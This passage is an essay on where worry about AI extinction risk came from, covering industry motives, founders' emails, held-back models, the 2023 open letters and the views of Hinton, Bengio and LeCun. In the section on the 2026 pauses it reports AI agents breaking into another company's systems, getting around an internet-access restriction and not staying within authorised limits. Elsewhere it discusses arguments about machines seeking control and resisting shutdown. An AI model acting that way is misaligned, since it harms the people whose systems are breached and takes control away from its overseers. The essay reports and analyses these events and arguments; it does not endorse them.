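Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), of the campaigning group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the companies were trying to avoid regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* opens with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril says AI executives have invented a different trick of flooding politicians with warnings about future dangers so that present ones look small. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, whose rules on existing harms threatened the companies' profits. By September the President of the European Commission was repeating warnings of extinction and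 praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

Other critics think the companies wanted regulation that would hurt their competitors. An AI researcher writing in The Conversation in 2023 noted that almost everything needed to build ChatGPT was in published research, so competitors could copy it. Altman had suggested that the government license trusted developers, and a licence would act as a "moat", meaning a barrier to rivals. The article also mentions in passing that Yudkowsky had been discussing the danger since well before 2020. Andrew Ng, who had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, lists further incentives for doomsaying in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. He says it lets a company play the saviour and might create work for businesses that help others comply with new rules. But he adds that individual motives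 are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about the policies.

Kayser-Bril also writes that official documents, such as the American government's from 2016 and the European Commission's from 2021, never mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. He is wrong about at least one of them. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in October 2016, describes a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control and, at worst, humans go extinct. It attributes the recent interest in this scenario to influential industry leaders, and advises that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. So officials had heard of the danger seven years before the letters of 2023. Kayser-Bril's claim is easier to defend if he means that the idea had no influence on policy until then.

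The companies also probably did not get what he thinks they wanted. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 kept its rules on discrimination and added special duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

### What the founders wrote first

Shane Legg finished his doctoral thesis in Lugano in 2008, two years before he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Most of it is mathematics on defining and measuring machine intelligence. In the last chapter, he argues that superintelligent machines might be possible, quotes Good on the intelligence explosion, and says the result could be unprecedented prosperity or some kind of nightmare. He writes that if we wait until such machines seem likely to appear soon, it will be too late to think the matter through. He recommends the Singularity Institute and mentions Yudkowsky's work on safety, but notes that none of that work had appeared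 in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

The thesis is a rather thin early statement of the argument about misaligned goals. Legg worries mainly about power, which he says amplifies whatever intention lies behind it, and he doesn't explain how a machine might acquire a bad one. He had a slight connection to the institute, which had given him a $10,000 prize. But by his own account the subject was almost taboo among researchers at the time, so writing about it was an unpromising way to start an academic career.

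Legg was blunter in 2011, in answers to questions from LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* places the interview a year after DeepMind's start and before Google bought the company. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg said that if this meant within a year of something like human-level AI, the answer was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind, and put even odds on human-level AI by 2028. He doubted that abstract safety work could get far until people knew how such a machine would work. He also worried that once the mainstream took notice, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

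DeepMind had nothing to sell to the public in 2011, and its co-founder's view that AI might kill people would have appealed to few customers. But the company needed investors, and its early backers included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. Concern about AI may have helped DeepMind raise money from this small group.

Altman gives a fuller statement in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a February 2015 blog post that calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thinks an engineered virus is more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. The machine needn't be evil, he says. It might wipe us out in pursuit of some other goal because it doesn't care about us, just as we wash our hands without ill will toward bacteria. Most goals, he argues, could make use of resources that people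 are using, and survival would be a useful subgoal for many programs even if nobody asked for it. He also says he learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often achieve what they are told to in ways nobody predicted.

Sam Altman's argument in his 2015 blog posts, *Machine Intelligence*, relies on instrumental convergence and indifference, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had described them, and he calls Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. He doesn't draw on language models, but he mentions computers that beat people at most games. He thought there had been little progress in forty years on the parts that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity, but that we might be "one algorithm away". The second post called for governments to regulate the development of machine intelligence. In an ideal world, he wrote, regulation would slow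 down the bad developers and speed up the good ones. He published both posts before OpenAI existed, so he wanted regulation to favour good developers before he had an AI company that could benefit from it.

Altman was already an investor, however. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) quotes him joking in an interview that June that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." He also said that in Barack Obama's place he would commit perhaps 100 billion dollars to AI safety research.

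The private emails of OpenAI's founders are better evidence than anything they published, because the founders were writing to one another and not to customers. Many came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like rewards if it worked. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he wanted bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

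The same emails show that the founders thought a lot about publicity. Musk wanted the public to root for them. He insisted on announcing a billion dollars in funding, because a hundred million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Altman that the whole point of the press release was to attract talented people. Altman had been planning a letter in favour of regulation, and suggested holding it back until the new laboratory was under way. Altman could then say that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed, although he had been publishing on the subject since February.

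A moral purpose could also help the founders recruit people who could earn more elsewhere. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, was offering new recruits a salary of 175,000 dollars and a bonus of about 125,000, while one of the people he wanted was getting 800,000 a year at Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff large counteroffers, he reported that everyone felt great and that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Yet the opening paragraphs the founders drafted for the press were about benefiting humanity, spreading the technology widely, and low pay, with no mention of extinction. If the founders thought fear would advertise their company, they didn't use it in the part they expected newspapers to quote.

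OpenAI's founders discussed the danger among themselves. Six days after OpenAI was announced, the blogger Scott Alexander, who took the risk seriously, published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex. It opens with a fable in which the authorities send every household instructions for a cheap nuclear device that destroys the hemisphere if anyone builds it slightly wrong. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in court papers sent Musk the article and warned him that making AI freely available might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that the worry applied if AI improved very suddenly and a safe one was harder to build than an unsafe one. He said OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered, "Yup."

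Each side in the lawsuit had reasons to release some emails and not others, so the collection isn't a fair sample. But neither side had any obvious reason to invent a shared belief that AI was dangerous. The trial settles little. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. It didn't have to decide whether he was right. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that the judge had made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers.

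Seven people who had held senior positions at OpenAI formed Anthropic in 2021. In its first announcement, that May, the company said that large AI systems could be unpredictable, unreliable and hard to understand, and that it meant to make progress on these problems. The announcement didn't mention extinction. Tallinn led the first investment, of $124 million. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Fortune in 2023 that his group had left OpenAI because it believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that something more was needed to make them safe. He was recalling the decision at a time when he had a company to promote. GPT-3 came out the year before Anthropic began, so the company's founding alone can't show that anyone worried before language models. Amodei's 2016 paper on the cleaning robot is better evidence of earlier concern, though it avoided superintelligence.

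In 2009 Katja Grace went to stay in California with people who were worried about AI, and found about twenty of them in the South Bay. DeepMind began the next year. In 2014 her friends mostly thought the danger was at least a decade away, and disagreed about whether that made it pointless to work on. By the time OpenAI started, she had worked at Yudkowsky's institute and run an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Anthropic began in 2021, twelve years after her first stay. She is relying on memory for some of this, but the texts of 2001 and 2006 show that the argument was in print when she says people were discussing it.

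AI executives got their concern about misaligned AI from people who had been arguing about it for years. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many of these executives interested in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Even if Altman meant his warnings in 2015, he may be using them to sell shares in 2026. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose purpose helped it hire cheaply, and investors now value it at $852 billion. We can't tell from his 2015 essay why he says similar things today. If he now says them for money, that doesn't change when the essay, or the book he recommended in it, was published.

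Companies with similar commercial interests have also taken opposite positions. In 2016, when Facebook was spending heavily on AI, Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and told developers to choose hope over fear. He said this years before Facebook had a language model to give away, and Altman was arguing the opposite before he had one to sell. Critics can still explain some of the disagreement by business models, because Facebook later gave its models away and a licensing system would have hurt it.

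### Two models that companies held back

Twice, a company has announced a model and called it too dangerous for general release. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only a small version. It said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

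Many AI researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing others from checking its work. The timing gives her accusation some support, since OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following month and took a billion dollars from Microsoft in July. In August, two recent Brown University graduates trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of computing and released it.

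The researchers OpenAI had asked to study the model found modest grounds for concern. People in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next size down. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. So the alarm was out of proportion to this model, and the delay achieved little once others could copy it. But OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment, and holding back a model for nine months is a small precaution if nobody knows what effects it will have.

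In spring 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Newport told PBS that Mythos was not a revolutionary jump in this ability, and that the problem had existed in "every model going all the way back to GPT 2". He said Anthropic had turned up the rhetoric, then announced about six weeks later that some added guardrails made the model fine to release. He suspected that the White House, which Anthropic had briefed on the danger, felt duped. His interviewer said the administration had by then forbidden foreign nationals to use the tool.

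Newport was surely exaggerating about GPT-2, which had trouble staying coherent for more than a paragraph. Independent tests partly support him on the size of the jump. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, managed about 12 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave Mythos at least 16. Other recent estimates have the figure doubling every four months or so. At that rate, a model one or two months later should reach 14 to 17 hours, so 16 would be an ordinary step. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so Mythos's true figure might be far higher. METR's tasks also aren't mainly about breaking into computers.

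The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models' autonomous cyber capability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports its finding that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend, which gives Anthropic's warning some support. A model can also be dangerous without being a revolutionary advance, because a small improvement can be enough to overcome existing defenses.

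Newport's complaint about the guardrails is weaker. A model can be dangerous without safeguards and tolerable with them, so what matters is whether the safeguards work. In June, Anthropic wrote in a system card that a later model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if unrestrained. But Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons, when a company that wanted only to frighten people could have decided that it had.

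Both episodes are poor tests of the worry about misaligned AI, because both companies said they held back mainly because of what people might do with the model. Even if GPT-2's staged release was purely for show, that is no evidence either way about whether a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Warnings are easy to make, so a company's actions are more informative when they require it to give something up. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted some outside tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools after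 an agent got around a restriction on internet access. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions left very expensive computers underused and gave competitors time to catch up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger is only marketing.

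But the pauses don't show that the companies acted out of concern for humanity, because a company that cared only about money could have done much the same. Another firm had been the victim of a break-in, and OpenAI might be liable. A senator opened an inquiry into it, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry. Business customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions while it has access to their files. WSOC-TV reported in May that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX were all planning to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in could spoil a share sale. OpenAI had also begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it had a new flagship to sell while it shelved the successor. The day after the news about the shelved model, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least 30 billion dollars from investors at a valuation of about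 1.4 trillion, so the pauses don't seem to have frightened investors.

Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had meanwhile dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The policy openly reflects how companies behave under competition, and it no longer commits Anthropic to pausing when a pause would hurt the company most.

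The pauses are better evidence about the systems than about executives' motives. Whether executives feared for humanity or for their share price, they thought the faults were real enough to act on. But these were faults in how agents were controlled, and concluding that AI could cause human extinction requires further argument.

### Did the worriers start the race?

Some critics accept that the founders were sincere, and think this made things worse. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj, a member of the effective altruism movement (whose followers try to work out how to do the most good), argues that people who feared AI supplied what the industry needed to build it. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and engineers train the model to earn better ratings. They meant it as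 a way of getting AI to do what people want, but it also turned programs that merely continued a text into assistants that people would pay for.

Members of the same circle worked out early how predictably language models improve with size. Henryaj thinks nobody would have risked hundreds of millions of dollars on training one without that finding. He quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI came to build GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand advanced chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred to move more gradually.

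A race was already part of the plan in 2015, when Altman wanted someone to build advanced AI before Google did. In February 2016, after telling Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, Musk wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He feared that DeepMind would use its lead to rule the world. DeepMind's founders had their own fears, so each group saw the other as the careless party it needed to beat. This closely resembles the arms race Legg had predicted in 2011, except that the people who panicked were the ones who had been worried first.

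Henryaj compares the company leaders with Leo Szilard, who kept his idea for a nuclear chain reaction quiet and pressed for a bomb only when he thought Germany was building one. He says the AI companies skipped the first stage, but admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. In 2017, Google researchers published the design that all these language models use, and by 2021 Google had its own conversational model, so the technology would probably have arrived without OpenAI. It might have arrived some years later, though, because Google had a profitable search engine to protect and was in less of a hurry to release a chatbot to the public.

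This criticism contradicts the claim that executives invented the danger to sell chatbots. If Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they feared what Google might build, their fear came before OpenAI had anything to sell.

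## Hinton, Bengio and the change of minds in 2023

Altman and Legg were warning about superintelligence before they had a product. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two scientists who did most to bring the warning to the public in 2023, came to it much later. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both signed the mild open letter of 2015, but they spent another eight years improving the technology and raised the alarm only after they had used systems like ChatGPT. Edesess would have been largely right if he had written only about these two men.

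### Hinton's dates

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, reports the earlier view that Hinton gave at a Royal Society conference. Hinton told Bostrom that he didn't expect AI for decades, "No sooner than 2070", and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", by which he meant that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The reporter then asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

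So seven years before ChatGPT, Hinton already doubted that people could control a superior machine. He said so only in an informal remark before drinks, and he didn't explain how a machine might come to have the wrong goals. But he knew of the problem before 2023.

By then Hinton had seen programs do things he had not expected to live to see. Rothman (2023) reports in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* that Hinton used to think of his work as a project that might succeed a century later. In 2023, when someone from Fox News asked him for an interview, he replied "Fox News is an oxy moron" and then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it astonished him by adding that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. He has also mentioned PaLM, a Google language model from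 April 2022 that could explain why a joke was funny, so his change of mind may have begun some months before ChatGPT was released.

Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving. He announced it at the start of May. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he obviously no longer thought so. A few days later he tweeted a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than us. He told The Spectator (*‘We may be history’*, 2023) that he had been unable to sleep for months.

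His main technical reason concerned the way digital systems learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Engineers can run many identical copies of a network and give each copy different data. Each copy $i$ works out a correction $g_i$ to the weights $w$, and the engineers apply the average of the $N$ corrections to all of them, scaled by a step size $\eta$:

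$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

When copies of a model share their corrections, each copy gains some of what the others learned. For GPT-3, each correction is a list of 175 billion numbers. People can't share knowledge this way, because no two brains are wired alike and so the strength of a connection in one brain means nothing in another. They have to use sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each. In Fortune (2023), Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it. Hinton adds in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that these models have far fewer connections than a brain but know about a thousand times as much as any one person.

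Hinton had known for years that copies of a neural network can share what they learn. Google engineers were training networks this way in 2012, before he joined the company. But he had assumed that the brain was the more powerful learner, and GPT-4 persuaded him that this might be wrong. The inference isn't conclusive, because a model that has read a large part of the internet ought to know more facts than a professor even if the brain is the better learner. Andrew Ng had pointed out in 2015 that people learn from far fewer examples than machines, and this was still true in 2023. People may therefore still learn more from each example, even though machines can gain more experience by sharing what they learn.

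The argument also concerns only what machines will be able to do. Hinton addressed why they might be dangerous at an MIT Technology Review conference. He said that someone would sooner or later let these systems create their own subgoals, and that a system would quickly see that getting more control helps with almost any other goal. This is instrumental convergence, a central argument of the book Bostrom had published the year before he and Hinton talked.

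Hinton's estimate of how soon the danger might arrive therefore changed a great deal, and his opinion on whether people could control a smarter machine changed much less. That may seem too small a change to keep a man awake for months, but a new date can cause a lot of alarm without any other change of opinion. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, and a 20 percent chance that it ends in catastrophe if it does. (The numbers are invented.) He puts the risk over that period at 2 percent. Then a program explains his joke. If he thinks such a program is nine times as likely to exist in a world where human-level AI is near as in one where it is far off, Bayes' rule gives:

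$$\frac{P(\text{near}\mid \text{joke})}{P(\text{far}\mid \text{joke})} = 9 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1$$

He now thinks there is an even chance that human-level AI is near, and the risk has risen to 10 percent, although he has learned nothing new about whether such machines are dangerous. His reasoning is sound if nine is a fair estimate, and much of the argument between experts in 2023 was, in effect, about that number.

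Self-interest explains little of Hinton's change of mind. He gave up a senior job at Google and had no company to promote. He was 75 and said his age was part of the reason he left, and he said he didn't think Google had done anything wrong.

### Bengio's two changes

In early 2015, around the time he signed the open letter, Bengio told Popular Science that most people didn't realise how primitive AI systems were. He said researchers would be baffled if they could build a machine as intelligent as a mouse in the near future. He also blamed journalists and some scientists for spreading a fear out of all proportion to reality. In signing the letter, he was calling for careful engineering.

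Bengio knew the argument about misaligned goals well before ChatGPT. In October 2019 he took part in a long public exchange on Facebook in which LeCun and Stuart Russell argued over instrumental convergence. David Krueger, who had been a student at Bengio's institute in Montreal, remembers how little AI researchers wanted to hear about the danger in those years.

Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023 and wrote in an essay the next month that he probably would not have done so a year earlier. He had changed his mind because progress had been unexpectedly fast. In July he told a committee of the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might come within a few years or decades. His estimate had therefore shifted about as much as Hinton's, and for the same reason.

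His opinion of the danger changed too. *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, which he posted in May 2023, sets out his argument in numbered hypotheses and claims. Brains are biological machines, so a machine could have human-level intelligence. A computer that learns as well as a person would surpass people, because computers also have advantages such as fast communication with one another. If such a system had its own goals and could act on them, it might do catastrophic harm, either because someone gave it a harmful goal or because it adopted one as a means to a goal that looked harmless. Bengio could have written most of this in 2015, because almost none of it depends on ChatGPT.

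In an August essay on the psychology of AI researchers, he asked why he hadn't. He thought he had looked away because people want to feel good about their work. This explanation is believable, and unusually frank for a man of his standing, but it doesn't show that his new view was right. If wanting to feel good about his work could mislead him for years, then another wish, such as wanting to be on the responsible side once his friends were worried, could have misled him in 2023. The numbered claims are better evidence of sound reasoning than the confession, because a reader can check them.

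### LeCun

Yann LeCun worked under Hinton as a young researcher, and in 2023 he led AI research at Meta, which had its own large language models. He saw the same developments as Hinton and Bengio but did not change his mind. That June, he called the fear of extinction "preposterously ridiculous".

Part of his reason concerned when human-level AI would arrive. He argued that a system trained only on text has no working model of the physical world and can't really plan, so it is less intelligent than a cat in the most important respects. He didn't consider language models a step towards human-level AI. In terms of the invented sum above, he therefore thought a program that could explain jokes was about as likely whether human-level AI was near or far off. He still held this view in September 2026. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, he called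 language models "not a viable path".

LeCun also rejected the danger itself. In 2019, in an article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and in the exchange on Facebook, he argued that evolution gave humans a drive to dominate because they are social animals, and that intelligence without that history would have no such drive. Yudkowsky had said much the same about selfishness in 2001. Russell replied, much as Omohundro would have, that a robot sent to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it's dead. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He expected them to make AI safe as they had made jet engines safe, by building it, finding the faults and fixing them.

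The comparison with jet engines is reasonable as long as faults appear early and someone survives to fix them. Yudkowsky assumed this too in 2001 but had dropped the assumption by 2006. LeCun's reply about safeguards also leaves open whether anyone knows which ones to add.

Like Hinton, LeCun had an opinion about the danger years before ChatGPT and kept it afterwards. They differed most over what the new systems implied about the future of AI. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and didn't want strict rules, but he had made the same arguments in 2019, when Meta had less reason to care. He later left and founded a company to develop a different kind of AI, so he now has a commercial interest in language models being a dead end.

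### Two letters in ten weeks

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated eight days later. It calls on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories won't. It argues through a series of questions, including whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and "risk loss of control of our civilization".

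Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* objects that these were merely rhetorical questions with no evidence behind them, which is fair to the part that most people read. The evidence is in the footnotes. Twelve works support the statement that AI can pose profound risks, and eleven of them predate ChatGPT, among them Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and books by Russell and Tegmark. Two papers support the statement that AI is now becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and both are about GPT-4. The institute was thus using an old argument about danger and new evidence about timing, as Hinton and Bengio did. (The older works don't all agree with the letter. The list starts with a paper by Emily Bender, who thinks talk of extinction hides present harms, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* found four experts who were unhappy about how the letter had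 used their work.)

Kahn (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatories two days later, and the institute's page now shows 31,810.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of the first signatories what they had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper without peer review, they emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe, and almost nobody expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory admitted to not having read the whole letter. Those interviewed signed because they thought companies were moving too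 fast, and they wanted regulators, developers or the public to notice. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, and people becoming too attached to chatbots.

People who answer such emails may not be typical, and 37 is a small sample. But the result makes it hard to assume that all 31,810 people who signed were afraid of misaligned AI. The same problem applies to the 2015 letter.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, left less room for this. Its single sentence of 22 words calls for making it "a global priority" to reduce the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of other risks on that scale. Krueger had suggested keeping it to one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said they had avoided the term "existential risk" because people read so many different things into it. Someone worried only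 about jobs could hardly sign the statement, but someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could.

Hinton and Bengio are the first signatories, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, also signed, but LeCun did not. Horvitz was by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

Nobody seems to have counted how many signatories of either document had spoken publicly about the danger before ChatGPT. Some had. Legg, Altman and Bill Gates, three of the first dozen names on the May list, had expressed concern about superintelligence by 2015, and the March signatories included Musk, Tallinn, Russell and Omohundro. But these signatories are famous, which makes them the easiest to check and the most likely to have said something earlier. A fair estimate would need a random sample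 from the full lists, and might well show that most signatories had not spoken publicly about the danger before ChatGPT.

The Center wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A belief is common knowledge in a group when its members hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this. A scientist who has worried privately for years may speak up once she learns that her colleagues worry too. Some of the apparent conversions of 2023 could have been old opinions that people now felt safe to express. That is hard to check afterwards, because anyone can claim to have been worried all along.

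### Are ghost stories contagious?

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google researcher, gave a concise version of the opposing explanation. In June 2023 she told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that there was no more evidence of an existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said, because it's exciting to be afraid. *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme* (Low, 2023), which reprints Heaven's article, also includes her account of how ChatGPT helped spread the fear. People are used to having conversations only with other people, so a program that converses seems like a person. They then find it plausible that the program could do other human things, such as want power, which Whittaker calls extrapolating without evidence.

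Her account fits the general public well. Eisikovits (2023), in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, also describes anxiety rising sharply with ChatGPT, and thinks it peaked with the statement in May. Very few of the people who became anxious that spring are likely to have read Omohundro.

Her claim about 1950 is too strong. The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Heaven summarises, reduces the argument to three premises: people might build a superintelligence, they might be unable to control it, and it might do things they don't want. GPT-4 was evidence for the first premise, at least if a machine with wide general ability is more likely to exist if superintelligence is possible. Nothing like it existed in 1950. François Chollet, a Google researcher who is cynical about the companies' motives, told Heaven that people took a sudden jump in ability as a sign of more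 to come. Andrew Ng, who had dismissed the fear in 2015, told Heaven that rapid progress had led scientists to think again and that he was keeping an open mind, but he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.

Whittaker's case was stronger on the other two premises. In the spring of 2023 there was little new evidence that advanced systems would resist control or have goals of their own, apart from some odd conversations with Bing. People had good reason to expect advanced systems sooner, but someone who had thought the whole argument silly in 2022 needed a further reason to find it convincing in 2023. Examining the argument for the first time would be such a reason, and Bengio seems to have done that.

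Economists have a model of how even sensible people can form a herd. Suppose the danger is as likely to be real as not. Each of a thousand experts has one private piece of evidence, which is twice as likely to point to danger if the danger is real as if it isn't, and they announce their opinions one after another. The first two both say there is danger. The third expert's evidence points the other way, but she knows what the first two must have seen. Multiplying the three pieces of evidence gives:

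$$2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$$

The odds are still two to one in favour of danger, so she says there is danger. The fourth expert can learn nothing from her answer, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. All one thousand experts agree, but their agreement reflects only the first two experts' evidence, which gives odds of four to one. If they had all written down their evidence privately and somebody had combined it, the result would have been close to certainty one way or the other.

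Intelligent, calm people can herd without frightening one another. A long list of signatures can be much weaker evidence than it looks. How much it adds depends on whether the signatories worked from their own evidence or from one another's opinions.

Hinton does well on this test. He named the observations that changed his mind and gave a technical argument that others could challenge. In the month the pause letter appeared, he told Google he was leaving, but he did not sign the letter. Bengio published his reasoning step by step. However, the two men have been close colleagues for decades and changed their minds at nearly the same time, so their conclusions shouldn't count as fully independent. LeCun belongs to the same circle and disagreed, so its members didn't have to agree. People who joined later and cited Hinton's and Bengio's worry as their reason do much worse on the test. Deferring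 to experts is often sensible, but it adds no evidence to what the experts already had.

Whittaker describes the fear as contagious, while other critics say it was organised. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* holds three wealthy donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, responsible for hundreds of groups devoted to the subject. Fast Company Middle East argues that the effective altruism movement, disgraced in late 2022 when Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, used the anxiety over ChatGPT to recover its reputation. Both may be partly right. The institute that wrote the pause letter was nine years old and had received money from Musk, and it could hardly have published the letter eight days after GPT-4's release if it had been starting from nothing. This explanation can account for how the fear spread in 2023, but it requires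 people who already held the belief and were waiting for an audience, which rules out the idea that ChatGPT created the fear.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* dismisses the fear as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the 1960s predictions of mass famine. Past false alarms are a reason for caution about new alarms, but a list that includes only false alarms doesn't show how often alarms are false.

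### 1,171 employees

Government interest in extinction risk faded fairly soon. Brookings noted that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 Paris summit, a shift it considered sensible for the time being. Interest might well have faded this way whether the fear had merely spread from person to person or was well founded but had to compete with other business.

A week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in in July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in one early version and 1,224 soon afterwards. They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities advancing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that no company or country could safely slow down alone, and asked the US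 government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field if that became necessary.

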